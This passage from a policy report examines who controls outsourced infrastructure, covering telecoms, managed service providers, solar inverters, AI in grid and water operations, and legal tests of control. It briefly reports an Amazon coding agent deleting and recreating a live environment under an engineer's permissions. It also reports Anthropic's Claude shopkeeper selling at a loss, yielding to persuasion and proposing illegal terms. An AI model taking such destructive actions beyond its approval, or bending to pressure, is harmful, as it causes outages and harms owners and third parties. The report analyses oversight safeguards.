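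In May 2025, four months before the outage, Optus's board approved a plan to take network work back from Nokia by May 2027. Rue then asked his staff to speed it up, according to iTnews' *Optus fast-tracks network operations insourcing from Nokia*, and the company set out to hire 150 people in Australia to overhaul its procedures. The original two-year timetable is twice as long as Puerto Rico's court allowed for replacing LUMA. Taking the work back should mean that the same company writes the instructions and carries them out. The timer and the national monitoring were Optus's own, so the move will not by itself correct such mistakes.

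### A faulty product is a different problem

In December 2018 many customers of O2, a British mobile operator, lost their mobile data because a certificate in Ericsson's software had expired. A certificate is a digital credential that one program uses to prove its identity to another, and it stops working on a fixed date. The defect was in the product that Ericsson supplied, so an operator whose staff followed every procedure would still have had the outage. The Optus failure, by contrast, came from a mistake in operating a firewall that worked as instructed.

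Defective products and faulty operation need different remedies. Taking the operation back in-house does little about a defective product. An operator can protect itself by testing software before installing it, tracking expiry dates and buying equipment from more than one maker, so that one defect does not stop everything. Faulty operation calls for control over changes, better monitoring and a clear division of work. The same company can be responsible for both equipment and operation, as Ericsson was at Sprint, where it made some of the equipment and ran the network.

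With an AI contractor, operator errors and product defects would be harder to tell apart. If a flaw in the model made it misjudge a certain kind of alert, each misjudgement would look like an operator's error even though a product defect caused it. Every network that used the same model could have the same failure, and replacing the contractor would not help if its successor used that model too.

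### What Britain requires of operators

Britain regulates contractors' access to telephone networks directly. The binding rules are in an Act, which Parliament strengthened in 2021, and in regulations made in 2022. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (current version 1.1, 14 July 2026) gives detailed guidance for companies with a relevant turnover of at least £50 million. They may meet their legal duties in another way, but Ofcom, the regulator, can make them explain why, and both Ofcom and the courts must take the code into account.

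The code applies to "third party administrators", which are outside companies with administrative access that lets them change how an operator's network works. Companies in the operator's own group also count. The code applies whether or not the administrator owns any equipment. It is an operating limit, a rule about who may run an asset and on what terms, whoever owns it.

| Matter | What the operator should do |
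|---|---|
| Accounts | Keep the right to set the permissions of every account the administrator uses |
| People | Keep a current list of the administrator's staff who can get in, and the right to have any of them removed |
| Way in | Allow no routine direct access to equipment; send it through the operator's own checkpoints, each time under a ticket or an approved change |
| Records | Log and record all of the administrator's access |
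| Other clients | Require separate accounts and workstations for each operator the administrator serves |
| Incidents | Require notice within 48 hours and a report on the root cause within 30 days |
| Failure to fix problems | Have a clause that allows exit without penalty |
| Replacement | Keep enough expertise to put the work out to tender at any time, and a plan to move it in-house or to another supplier |

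These measures have applied to new contracts of the largest operators since 31 March 2024, and should cover all contracts by 31 March 2027. Operators must also require their suppliers to support security audits. Such a requirement would have settled part of the dispute between TransCo and NGCP in the Philippines. Where possible, operators should not let a company that helps run the network audit it.

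The department says operators "cannot outsource this responsibility to third parties" and need enough staff of their own to meet it. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in its *Regulatory Outlook*, reads the new version as requiring enough in-house capability to understand and appraise what suppliers do. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the operator has to keep some real authority as well as formal authority.

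The last row of the table is a weaker safeguard than it may look. A company needs far fewer people to choose a new contractor than to run a national network, and the plan may simply name another supplier. The regulations also legally require operators to have a written plan, at all times, for keeping the network in normal operation if a supplier stops its work, but a plan does not ensure that they have trained staff to do so. The code comes closer to ensuring this. Under its measures, operators should keep technical experts in Britain who understand how their networks run, and should normally use staff based in Britain to operate the systems that oversee the network. Even so, an operator could probably comply and still need months to resume the work itself.

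The code would have helped only partly at Optus. Nokia had an approved request for the job, so a checkpoint that admits only approved changes would have let the change through. Logs would have shown afterwards who locked the gateway. The most useful measure would probably have been a written division of responsibilities between operator and supplier, if it had been detailed enough to specify who diverts the traffic. Most of the other measures protect against intruders or against an administrator that exceeds its instructions, and Nokia was neither.

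An AI contractor with administrative access would fall under the code even if it owned nothing. But the code's access rules are framed around human staff. The list of staff and the right to remove them have no obvious equivalent for software that can run many copies at once, and it is unclear where such software would be "based". The closest provisions concern service accounts, which run automated processes and belong to no individual user. Under these provisions, operators should give each account a single task and only the permissions that task needs, but they have until the end of 2029 to do so.

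## Kaseya and solar inverters, where one company could reach many owners' equipment

Nokia's mistake in Australia cut off customers of one telephone company. A managed service provider may hold control credentials for hundreds of clients, so one break-in or bad update can affect them all. In July 2021 criminals attacked Kaseya's software, which many such providers use to manage their clients' computers.

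### One program, many clients

Kaseya makes a program called VSA that lets providers monitor and maintain clients' computers remotely. On 2 July the criminals used a weakness in it to spread ransomware, which makes a victim's files unreadable until the victim pays. Three days later, Kaseya (2021) said it had learned of a possible attack at about 2 p.m. that day and acted within the hour to shut off access.

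| Level | Affected | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Kaseya's direct customers | About 50 | 35,000 |
| Service providers among those 50 | About 35 | |
| Businesses that relied on Kaseya's customers | 800 to 1,500 | 800,000 to 1,000,000 |

The first row comes from ITPro's *Up to 1,500 organizations compromised in Kaseya ransomware attack*, the second from Gately (2021), *Kaseya Ransomware Attack 'Going to Be Another SolarWinds'*, and the third from The Star's *Number of victims in major ransomware attack still unclear* (2021). Each provider's breach hit an average of 23 to 43 businesses, but the number varied widely. One provider, VelzArt, reportedly had 200 to 300 clients affected, according to Dark Reading's *Kaseya releases security patch as companies continue to recover*, which would be at least an eighth of Kaseya's total.

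Outside experts suspected that Kaseya's count was too low. REvil, the criminal group responsible, boasted of infecting more than a million devices. Combined with Kaseya's upper figure, that would mean more than 660 devices per business, which is implausible for clients that mostly had fewer than 30 employees. Either Kaseya had missed many victims or the criminals were exaggerating, as they had reason to do.

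Some victims had no dealings with Kaseya. The attack reached a supplier that maintained the tills of the Swedish supermarket chain Coop, which closed hundreds of shops when the tills stopped working. Coop could have checked that supplier's security, but it had no contract with Kaseya, whose program had failed.

Stopping the attack also disrupted providers that had escaped it. Kaseya switched off its hosted version of VSA and advised customers who ran the program on their own servers to switch those off too. CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*, guidance from the American cybersecurity agency, notes that Kaseya found no evidence of a breach among its hosted customers but did not begin restoring their service until 11 July. Providers that had escaped the attack therefore lost their main tool for nine days. A utility that shared an AI operator with many others would face the same problem if someone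 had to switch the system off everywhere because of a fault at one client.

### Failing together

A shared provider can make each client safer and still make a disaster more likely. Suppose 1,000 waterworks run their own computers, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious outage in any year. About ten will fail in a typical year, and the chance that 30 or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million.

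Now suppose that all of them hire the same provider. It is ten times as reliable, with a 0.1% chance of failure a year, but its failure would stop all 1,000. The average number of outages falls from ten a year to one, but there is now about a 3% chance over 30 years that every waterworks fails at once. If that happened, waterworks that normally lend each other crews and spare parts would have nobody to borrow from.

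An inspector who visited any one of these waterworks would see only an improvement, because the added risk is visible only across all the clients together. Real cases fall between the two extremes. The Kaseya attack reached less than 0.2% of the businesses that relied on Kaseya's customers. Kaseya credits its quick shutdown with sparing thousands more, though it has an interest in saying so.

The 35 providers in the Kaseya attack were separate companies that used the same program, so a cap on how many systems one operator may run would not have kept their clients from failing together. The cap would not help either if dozens of small contractors all ran the same AI model.

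### Inverters that stopped working

Solar panel owners can depend on a distant company without hiring an operator. Panels produce direct current, which an inverter converts into the alternating current the grid uses. Many inverters connect to the internet so that the maker can fix faults and update the software. The buyer owns the inverter, and usually no contract puts the maker in charge of running it.

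In November 2024 some American owners' inverters stopped working and showed an error message telling them to contact their dealer. heise online's *Photovoltaics* reported that the devices came from Sol-Ark, an American brand that uses hardware and software from the Chinese maker Deye. The BornCity blog post *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* dates the first shutdowns to 15 November. According to EG4 Electronics (2024), messages on the devices referred to exclusivity agreements, which suggests a dispute over who had the right to sell Deye's products in a given market. EG4 sells rival inverters, so it had an interest in publicising the episode.

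Deye told heise online that only "a few inverters" had displayed a message. It is unclear whether somebody sent a command or whether the software contained a check that disabled devices sold through the wrong dealer. Either way, people who fully owned their equipment lost the use of it over an agreement they were presumably not party to. Philippine officials had only alleged that a foreign company could switch off equipment it did not own.

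One household's inverter makes no difference to a power grid, but if 100,000 household systems of 10 kilowatts (kW) each stopped at once on a sunny day, the grid would lose 1,000 MW of supply, as much as the demand that ERCOT cut off in Texas with its first order.

Chinese makers such as Huawei and Sungrow have an estimated 80% of the global inverter market (Pacheco, 2026, *EU moves to ban high-risk inverters from China over cybersecurity threats*). How much European capacity they could switch off also depends on how many of the inverters in Europe are online, and on whether a maker can send them commands or only read their data.

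### Lithuania's ban on remote access

On 12 November 2024, three days before the first reported Deye shutdowns, Lithuania's parliament voted to block Chinese companies' remote access to the control systems of larger solar farms, wind farms and batteries. LRT's *Lithuania passes law to block Chinese access* (2024) reports a vote of 79 to 1, with six abstentions. Lithuania then had more than 1,000 solar and wind farms above the law's 100 kW threshold, and some used Chinese control systems that the manufacturers could access remotely.

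The law bars companies from any country that Lithuania's national security strategy classes as a threat, including China, from having access that would let them change a plant's output remotely or turn it on or off. New plants had to comply from 1 May 2025 and existing ones by 1 May 2026, according to pv magazine's *Lithuania bans remote Chinese access to solar, wind, storage devices* (2024). Plant operators must add safeguards, and grid operators must refuse to connect a plant that does not comply, according to *Lithuanian parliament bans remote access of companies from China* by ESMC, a lobby group for European solar manufacturers that had campaigned on the issue. LRT and pv magazine described the law before either deadline, so their articles do not show how many existing plants complied in time.

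Lithuania considered banning Chinese equipment from its solar and wind farms altogether but dropped the idea, partly because the equipment is cheap, pv Europe reports. According to pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar*, anyone may still sell and install Chinese inverters, and the law applies only when a maker remotely updates or maintains them, or changes their settings, without involving a third party.

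The Lithuanian rule is almost purely a limit on operation, unlike the Philippine cap on foreign shareholdings, which limits ownership. As ESMC words the rule, a Chinese investor could own a Lithuanian solar farm as long as it had no remote control over the output.

The law has three weak points. A local company may install a maker's update without being able to tell what it does. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, that company would have formal authority over the update, but the maker would keep much of the real authority. The law also does little about a lock already in the software, which may be what happened with Deye. And the threshold leaves out household systems, so the maker could still reach the 100,000 rooftops in the example above.

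The threshold also keeps the law enforceable, because inspectors can check the access settings of about 1,000 plants but not those of every rooftop system. A rule for small systems would probably have to apply to the makers, for instance by limiting the commands their servers can send.

### Europe's money and Britain's ministers

The European Commission has relied on its control of funding, adopting guidance in April 2026 that bars EU money from energy projects whose inverters come from "high-risk" suppliers, meaning those from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The guidance covers European Investment Bank loans. According to ESS News' *EU funding ban on high-risk inverters*, it also applies to wind power and batteries. "We are already facing concrete risks," a spokesperson said in pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026).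 An official later said that evidence from several member states, some of it classified, showed that these countries could in the worst case cause blackouts.

Projects that connect to the EU grid had to exclude such suppliers immediately. Projects already in preparation kept the older terms if the Commission had been notified of them by 1 May and they came up for decision before 1 November, pv Europe reports. Projects without a grid connection have until 15 April 2027 to exclude these suppliers. The Commission can grant exceptions, for example where the change would delay a project by more than a year.

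The Commission expects switching suppliers to raise the total cost of a large solar installation by less than 2%. It puts inverters at about 5% of that cost, which implies that it expects the replacement inverters to cost up to 40% more.

SolarPower Europe, the industry's main trade body, objected that the Commission had published no written justification or scope and had not assessed the impact. It said the policy was already delaying projects (Norman, 2026, *EU's Chinese inverter ban causing 'deep uncertainty' with lack of clarity*). ESMC (2026) welcomed the decision and said Western factories could meet the demand at competitive prices, though ESMC's members would gain the orders. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU rejected the idea that Beijing might use energy equipment as a weapon and asked for neutral rules. The Commission nevertheless kept its November deadline (Euronews, 2026,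 *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters*).

The funding rule does less about remote control than Lithuania's law. It does not cover inverters that are already installed, which an official called a matter for later measures. *Ban on high-risk PV inverters to impact 14% of EU solar demand* (2026) estimates that the rule affects only about 14% of forecast European demand to 2030, presumably because most projects are built without EU money. Wider measures were still under discussion in late November. A draft described in *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) would name companies instead of countries, and an expert group has recommended restrictions in every part of the market, including panels that plug into a household socket.

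The British government sought a more direct power in amendments published in August 2026. They would let a senior minister order managed service providers, and companies in sectors such as energy and water, to stop buying from a supplier or to disable equipment already installed. Martin (2026) reports in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that the public notice would have to name the company that received the order but not the supplier. This secrecy is awkward when the risk comes from a shared supplier, because its other clients might not learn that they were exposed unless they received orders of their own.

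### Regulating the providers themselves

The EU regulates managed service providers directly under NIS2, its 2022 directive on the cybersecurity of essential services. Medium and large providers must manage their risks and report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A provider answers mainly to the authorities of the country where it has its main EU base, even if its clients are elsewhere. One regulator can therefore see the whole business, but clients depend on that country's diligence. Member states had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law, and Ireland's government published its bill only in 2026, according to Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (2026).

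Britain's equivalent, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, is close to becoming law. The House of Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords on 24 November 2026, and the bill returns to the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The government has estimated that the bill will cover between 900 and 1,100 managed service providers, the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. Further regulations must set out the details before the duties take effect.

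Under the bill, a company provides a managed service if it has a contract for the ongoing management of a customer's IT and connects to the customer's systems to do the work, whether remotely or on site. It doesn't matter who owns the systems. The UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025) gives examples of what would count.

| Service | Would the provider be covered? |
|---|---|
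| Managing a business's networks and applications through a connection to them | Yes |
| Ongoing management of a customer's firewalls | Yes |
| Remotely managing IT that monitors operational technology | Yes |
| Supplying, maintaining or updating industrial control systems, with no other IT management | No |
| Selling software, with occasional remote updates | No |
| Installing a system without managing it afterwards | No |

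Providers in the first group must register with the Information Commission, the data-protection regulator, and protect the systems they rely on. They must report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72. They must then identify and warn the customers it has probably harmed. Ransomware works much faster, so a warning after three days would have helped few of Kaseya's victims, though it could help clients whose data thieves had copied. The government's paper describes such a case from May 2024, when an incident at one provider exposed data on about 270,000 current and former members of the armed forces.

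The definition would probably leave out both Kaseya, which sold the affected version of VSA as a product that customers ran themselves, and Deye, which makes equipment. The British rules would apply to the service providers that used VSA, but small ones are exempt unless they qualify for designation as critical suppliers. That exemption could matter a good deal, since many of these providers served dentists and other small local businesses.

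Another part of the bill is closer to the inverter problem. It would regulate "large load controllers", companies that adjust the electricity use of many customers' appliances, according to the UK government's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill impact assessment*. A company counts as large based on the total load it can control, however small each appliance is. Lithuania's threshold, by contrast, applies to each plant separately.

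For an AI contractor, the line between IT and operational technology would matter most. A company whose AI system maintained a waterworks' office computers would have to register. If the system ran only the pumps, the company would probably be exempt as a supplier of operational technology. The government responds that the waterworks already has legal duties to secure its control systems. But if the same AI system ran the pumps at 50 other waterworks, each would be responsible for checking only its own pumps, and none would have the right to see what had gone wrong at the others.

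## AI systems that already do part of the operator's work

Most AI systems that utilities have described control far less than one that would run the pumps at 50 waterworks. Power companies use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, as Wilden reported in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026). But a few systems already switch equipment without waiting for a person. In December 2025, an AI agent, a program that takes actions by itself, interrupted a service at Amazon's cloud business while using an engineer's permissions.

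### How much the software decides

An AI system in a control room may only forecast, or it may also recommend an action, carry one out after a person approves it, or act alone within limits that people set in advance. The power-grid entries in the table come from ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) and from *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an assessment by the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory.

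| Deployment | What the software does | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, Texas | Predicts battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers | Forecasts |
| Pacific Gas and Electric, California | Predicts storm outages so that crews can prepare | Forecasts |
| California's grid operator (pilot in 2025) | Helps staff assess reports of equipment outages | Recommends |
| ERCOT (in development in 2025) | Flags wrong market prices and looks for the cause | Recommends |
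| Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, in its default setting | Changes software and computer systems | Acts after approval |
| Entergy Louisiana | Predicts transformer failures and reroutes power around faults | Acts alone when rerouting |
| Wildfire detection in California | Can cut power to a line when it detects a high fire risk | Acts alone within set bounds |
| Sewers of South Bend, Indiana | Moves valves to use spare room in the pipes | Acts alone within set bounds |

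ERCOT's tools forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead, and update every hour. The main forecast averages the predictions of seven models, and a separate neural network helps in extreme weather. The tools don't send commands, but their forecasts influence the operators who do. Suppose the batteries in Texas can supply 5,000 MW, and the forecast shows two hours of charge when they hold only one. The operators might put off cutting demand and then lose 5,000 MW an hour earlier than they expected. By 1:50 a.m. in the 2021 storm, ERCOT had told utilities to cut the same amount.

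AI can also catch errors that people miss. ERCOT checks market prices with fixed rules, and some errors have gone unnoticed for more than six months. Staff at California's grid operator read large numbers of outage reports, often under time pressure, and were testing an assistant meant to speed this up.

ERCOT also thinks that large language models could recommend actions in emergencies, including power cuts, though in 2025 this was only a possibility. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy is now paying for AI tools that support grid operators in real time. In 2021 ERCOT's staff gave three orders within ten minutes to cut power. At that speed, staff could not examine a recommendation closely, so the software would have much of the real authority even though they gave the order.

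Entergy's system goes further. Stewart and colleagues write that it predicts which transformers are about to fail, so that crews can replace them, and automatically reroutes power and isolates faults. They write that it has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes without power, or about 90 minutes per outage. The software controls equipment only when it reroutes power and isolates faults, and it is unclear how many of the 536 outages this prevented.

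Software has controlled some water equipment for years. South Bend's sewers have more than 100 sensors, and a program uses their readings to open and close valves during storms. It runs a simulated market in which parts of the network bid for spare capacity, and holds water back where there is room. In 2025, Deutsche Telekom announced an agent, built with Google, that looks for faults in its mobile network and can correct them. Engineers decide whether such an agent needs approval before it acts.

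Engineers can also put another program between the AI system and the equipment. In one design that Stewart and colleagues describe, a neural network proposes an action and a conventional program checks it against the physics of the grid. The check would reject an action that overloaded a line, but not one that was unwise for another reason, such as blacking out a gas plant that supplies power stations.

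### The advice of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives voluntary advice to companies that run infrastructure. CISA and its Australian counterpart led the work, and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom took part.

The agencies sort uses of AI by how close the software is to the machinery, using a common framework that puts sensors and valves at level 0, the controllers that drive them at level 1, control-room systems at levels 2 and 3, and office networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically run on office networks, sometimes using data exported from the plant. Some modern level 1 controllers already run small models that balance loads or keep a process in a safe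 state.

The agencies tell operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. They add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because the models can invent plausible but false information. AI models have improved a lot since the agencies wrote this, which weakens the objection. Other concerns depend less on how good the model is. Problems can escalate before staff notice them, and auditors may be unable to trace why a system did something.

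A person in the loop also needs useful information. The agencies want operators to compare a system's false alarms with the number of real faults. When faults are rare, even an accurate system can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a utility has 10,000 transformers, of which 20 will fail next month. A model that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy ones will produce about 218 warnings, of which only about one in 12 is real. Staff who investigate every warning will spend most of that time on healthy transformers, and staff who get used to false alarms may dismiss a real one, as Nokia's engineers dismissed the first alert in the Optus failure.

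The agencies' most concrete protection is a one-way flow of data. The plant sends readings out to the AI system, which gets no control credentials and no standing connection back into the plant. The system therefore can't open a valve, however badly it behaves, but it can still influence operations by giving bad advice.

The agencies also tell operators what to ask of their suppliers:

- Suppliers should disclose which products contain AI and where the models run.
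- They should warn customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.
- Contracts should limit how the supplier uses the plant's data, and should let the operator switch AI features off.
- Operators should ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection.

A large utility can probably get such terms. Small utilities often lack the bargaining power to make suppliers change their products, according to Stewart and colleagues, and they also tend to buy AI from third parties instead of building it, so they depend most on suppliers' promises.

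Operators should also be able to do without the AI system. CISA and its partners advise them to set in advance the performance level below which a plant goes back to conventional automation or manual control, and to include AI failures in their emergency plans. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, and suggest teaching them to check the system's output against other sources, such as voltage readings or their own senses. Training preserves skills only among the people who remain, so it would do little for a waterworks that had replaced most of its control-room staff.

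All of this assumes that the infrastructure company is separate from the AI system and decides how to use it. With an AI contractor, the operator would be the AI system. The agencies advise giving the operator the power to disable AI features, but that would be little use in that case, so the owner would need that power instead.

### What American grid rules cover

In September 2025 Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity industry and expected standards to lag behind its use. They propose matching safeguards to the consequences of an error. An automatic report on a household's energy use needs few safeguards, while software that disconnects lines to protect the grid may need a conventional backup and a manual mode. INL's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) turns this into five steps for utilities. A utility first picks possible uses and examines the consequences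 of failure, and can stop there. If it continues, it checks that it has the resources and then chooses safeguards.

In November 2024, NERC published a paper on AI in real-time operations that treated AI as an aid to operators and imposed no requirements. PJM was also cautious that month, writing in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI had enormous potential but would not reach it overnight.

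NERC's binding cybersecurity rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, mostly predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it, according to a post on Energy Central. In January 2026 NERC published a plan for updating them. One aim was to test the standards against new risks, including AI (Buchanan, 2026, *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap*).

The plan also identified a gap in the CIP standards, which apply most strictly to systems whose failure would have a medium or high impact on the grid. According to the American Public Power Association, Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, said that a growing share of important technology, including "third-party operators," falls outside those stricter rules. A contractor that runs 100 small solar farms could fall outside them, even though one mistake could affect every farm.

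*FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities, reports that FERC staff found affiliates and suppliers with combined control over many generators. Some shared control centres were rated low-impact. The auditors also raised the issue of AI tools' access to protected systems under a standard on staff and their training, so a rule written for employees now has to cover software, as with Britain's telecoms code.

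A supplier can also change an AI system after the utility has approved it. The CIP standards require utilities to record the approved configuration of their systems and track changes to it. But Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* explains that when a supplier updates the model behind a tool, the tool may behave differently while the recorded configuration stays the same. The utility might then be relying on a system it never tested. Lithuania's rule for solar farms has a similar weakness.

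In September 2026 New York's regulators warned that the growing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). The following month an expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". If that is right, the dependency is hard to supervise as well as hard to reverse, because a utility that can't explain what its software did can't show a regulator whether its own staff were in charge.

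### An agent with an engineer's permissions

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a system at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, had been down for 13 hours in mid-December. People familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said the company treated such tools as an extension of their users and gave them the same permissions. A second person would normally have had to approve the changes, but nobody did.

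Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". The company said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had wider permissions than expected. It called AI's involvement a coincidence because another tool or a manual command could have caused the same problem. It also said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of its two regions in mainland China. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

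According to both accounts, the agent could delete the environment because its user's permissions allowed it and nobody else had to approve. They differ on whether it mattered that an AI system was using those permissions. Amazon is right that a person could have done the same, but a company that gives an experienced engineer wide permissions relies partly on her judgement not to use all of them. It cannot assume that an agent using her permissions will show the same restraint.

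Mandatory review makes sense on either account, because it would stop a careless engineer as well as a careless agent. This operating limit slows the work, which matters little when engineers are updating a billing tool but would matter in a grid emergency. Physical damage, such as a burst water main, also can't be undone by restoring a backup, whereas engineers can often rebuild a deleted software environment.

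### A shop that an AI system ran but did not own

In spring 2025, Anthropic put a version of its Claude model in charge of a very small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, to test what happens when an AI system runs a whole business. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, helped run the experiment. The system, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, and people from Andon Labs filled the fridge when it asked them to. Although it could not own anything, it controlled the shop through its access to the messages, prices and suppliers.

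Under Claudius, the shop's value fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to customers who argued for them, and for a time told people to pay into an account that did not exist. Anthropic suspected that this was partly because the model's training to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests.

A second round, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and better tools, and the shop mostly made a profit. Procedures such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped a good deal. An AI "chief executive" meant to supervise it helped less. Claudius was still easy to persuade. It was ready to agree to a fixed price for a future delivery of onions, a kind of contract that American law bans, until someone pointed this out. It also offered a person work as a security guard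 for less than California's minimum wage.

These were models from 2025, and later ones can manage much longer and harder jobs. A better model may still be too willing to please, because that weakness comes from how it deals with people rather than a lack of skill. On a power grid, a large factory might persuade the operator to spare it from the next round of cuts, and other customers would lose power instead. ERCOT's published thresholds and Anthropic's checklists both work against this by leaving less to negotiate.

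### The European Union's duties for infrastructure

The high-risk category of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes AI systems meant to serve as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

| Who | Main duties for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name | Manage risks throughout the system's life; document it; make it keep logs; meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity; design it so that people can oversee and stop it |
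| Deployer, which uses the system in its work | Follow the instructions; assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it; monitor the system; keep its logs for at least six months; stop using it and report if it poses a serious risk |

The Act also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of what it calls automation bias, the habit of approving whatever software recommends. A deployer must therefore give its supervisors more than formal authority, though the law cannot guarantee that they will understand the system well enough to overrule it.

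These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review. For AI that is a safety component of a product covered by EU safety law, such as a lift, they apply from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the duties begin are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The duties apply regardless of who owns the infrastructure, so a contractor that used AI to protect a city's water supply would be a deployer even if the city owned every pipe. It is less clear which systems count as safety components. The Act's introductory text describes them as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, such as water-pressure monitors. By that description, an AI system that sounded an alarm when the pressure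 fell would be high-risk, but one that ran the pumps every day might not be, because the waterworks could not function without it. The Act's own definition suggests that the second system would also be high-risk, since it includes components whose failure would endanger people's health or safety. A court would probably give the definition more weight, but until one rules, a contractor whose AI system runs the plant could argue that the strictest duties do not apply to it.

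## Whether an AI contractor would count as being in control under existing legal tests

The EU's AI Act imposes duties for particular uses of software. Other laws depend on who controls an asset, and regulators and courts have had to decide who that is when an owner hires someone else to run it. Lawmakers could use the tests they developed to write a rule on what AI legal persons may control, rather than what they may own.

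A hypothetical contract shows how the tests differ. A city hires a company to run its water network for 15 years, and an AI system makes the company's decisions. The city keeps title to the plants, pumps and pipes, sets the tariffs and approves any investment above $5 million. The company holds the control credentials, hires the shift staff and pays the running costs out of a fixed annual fee. The city can end the contract early only for a serious breach.

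A ban on AI systems holding title would not affect this contract or one on LUMA's terms. Cheong (2026), in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, warns that the line between managing another's property and holding one's own "can dissolve quickly in practice". Cheong makes the remark in passing, without a supporting case, about a fictional novelist who wants his AI companion to manage his estate after his death. Cheong fears that many such companions could use inherited wealth to influence markets or elections, and would for now let them do little more than pay agreed expenses. The water company also could not sell the city's pipes, whereas a manager with full power over an estate might sell a house. But for 15 years the company would decide when the pumps run and who may touch them, which is most of what the owner of a waterworks does from day to day.

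### The American foreign-investment rule

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews deals that could give foreigners control of an American business. *§ 800.208 Control*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines control as the power, "direct or indirect, whether or not exercised", to decide important matters affecting a business. That power can come from shares and board seats, but also from "contractual arrangements" or "other means". The rule lists ten such matters, including selling the main assets and dismissing senior managers.

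The city would still decide most of the ten matters for its water business. The company would probably decide how to protect confidential technical information and who gets the jobs that involve sensitive technology. Deciding those two matters may be enough for control. In one of the rule's worked examples, a foreign fund that buys 7% of a business controls it because the fund can also terminate the business's significant contracts. Unlike the fund, the water company would hold no shares, but the definition does not require any.

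In a further example, two partners each hold 49% of a partnership, but a general partner with 2% has sole authority over everything important and so controls it alone. By the same reasoning, an AI system inside the company that made all its decisions would control it even if people held every share. This would cover an AI manager whom nobody had formally appointed, whereas Ohio's bill might not.

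However, CFIUS can review only a "transaction", and *31 C.F.R. § 800.249* (2020) sets a higher bar for operating contracts. A long-term lease or concession counts only if the operator "makes substantially all business decisions" about the business as if it were the owner. The corresponding provision in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) mentioned only leases. Tariffs and large investments are business decisions, so the water contract would probably not count.

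The regulation's own example partly supports that reading. A foreign company signs a 99-year concession to run a toll road, but the owner must carry out safety and security functions and monitor the operator continuously, and can terminate for breach. Under the regulation, this is not a transaction. In the water deal, the city can also terminate for breach, but the water company does most of the safety work because it treats the water and runs the pumps. If the city stopped monitoring as well, the example would give little support for excluding the deal, and only the city's power over tariffs and investment would keep it outside the rule.

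The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Transactions by Foreign Persons Involving Real Estate* (2020) extend review to some purchases, leases and concessions of land. They would not help here, because the Code of Federal Regulations defines a concession under those rules as a right to develop or operate infrastructure for certain ports.

The best-known decision about an operator that did not own its facility concerns a port. In 2018 COSCO, a Chinese state-owned shipping group, was buying Orient Overseas, which ran a container terminal in Long Beach, California, on a 40-year lease. CFIUS cleared the takeover on condition that COSCO agree to sell the terminal to an unrelated buyer acceptable to the government, according to Long Beach Business Journal's *Chinese Shipping Line Receives Approval for Acquisition of Middle Harbor Operator*. *Divesting Port Property Due to a National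 Security Risk*, by the port's lawyers at Nossaman, calls this a forced divestiture of a leasehold interest. An American infrastructure fund bought the terminal for $1.78 billion, according to the South China Morning Post's *US security concerns force Cosco-owned Orient Overseas to sell Long Beach port*.

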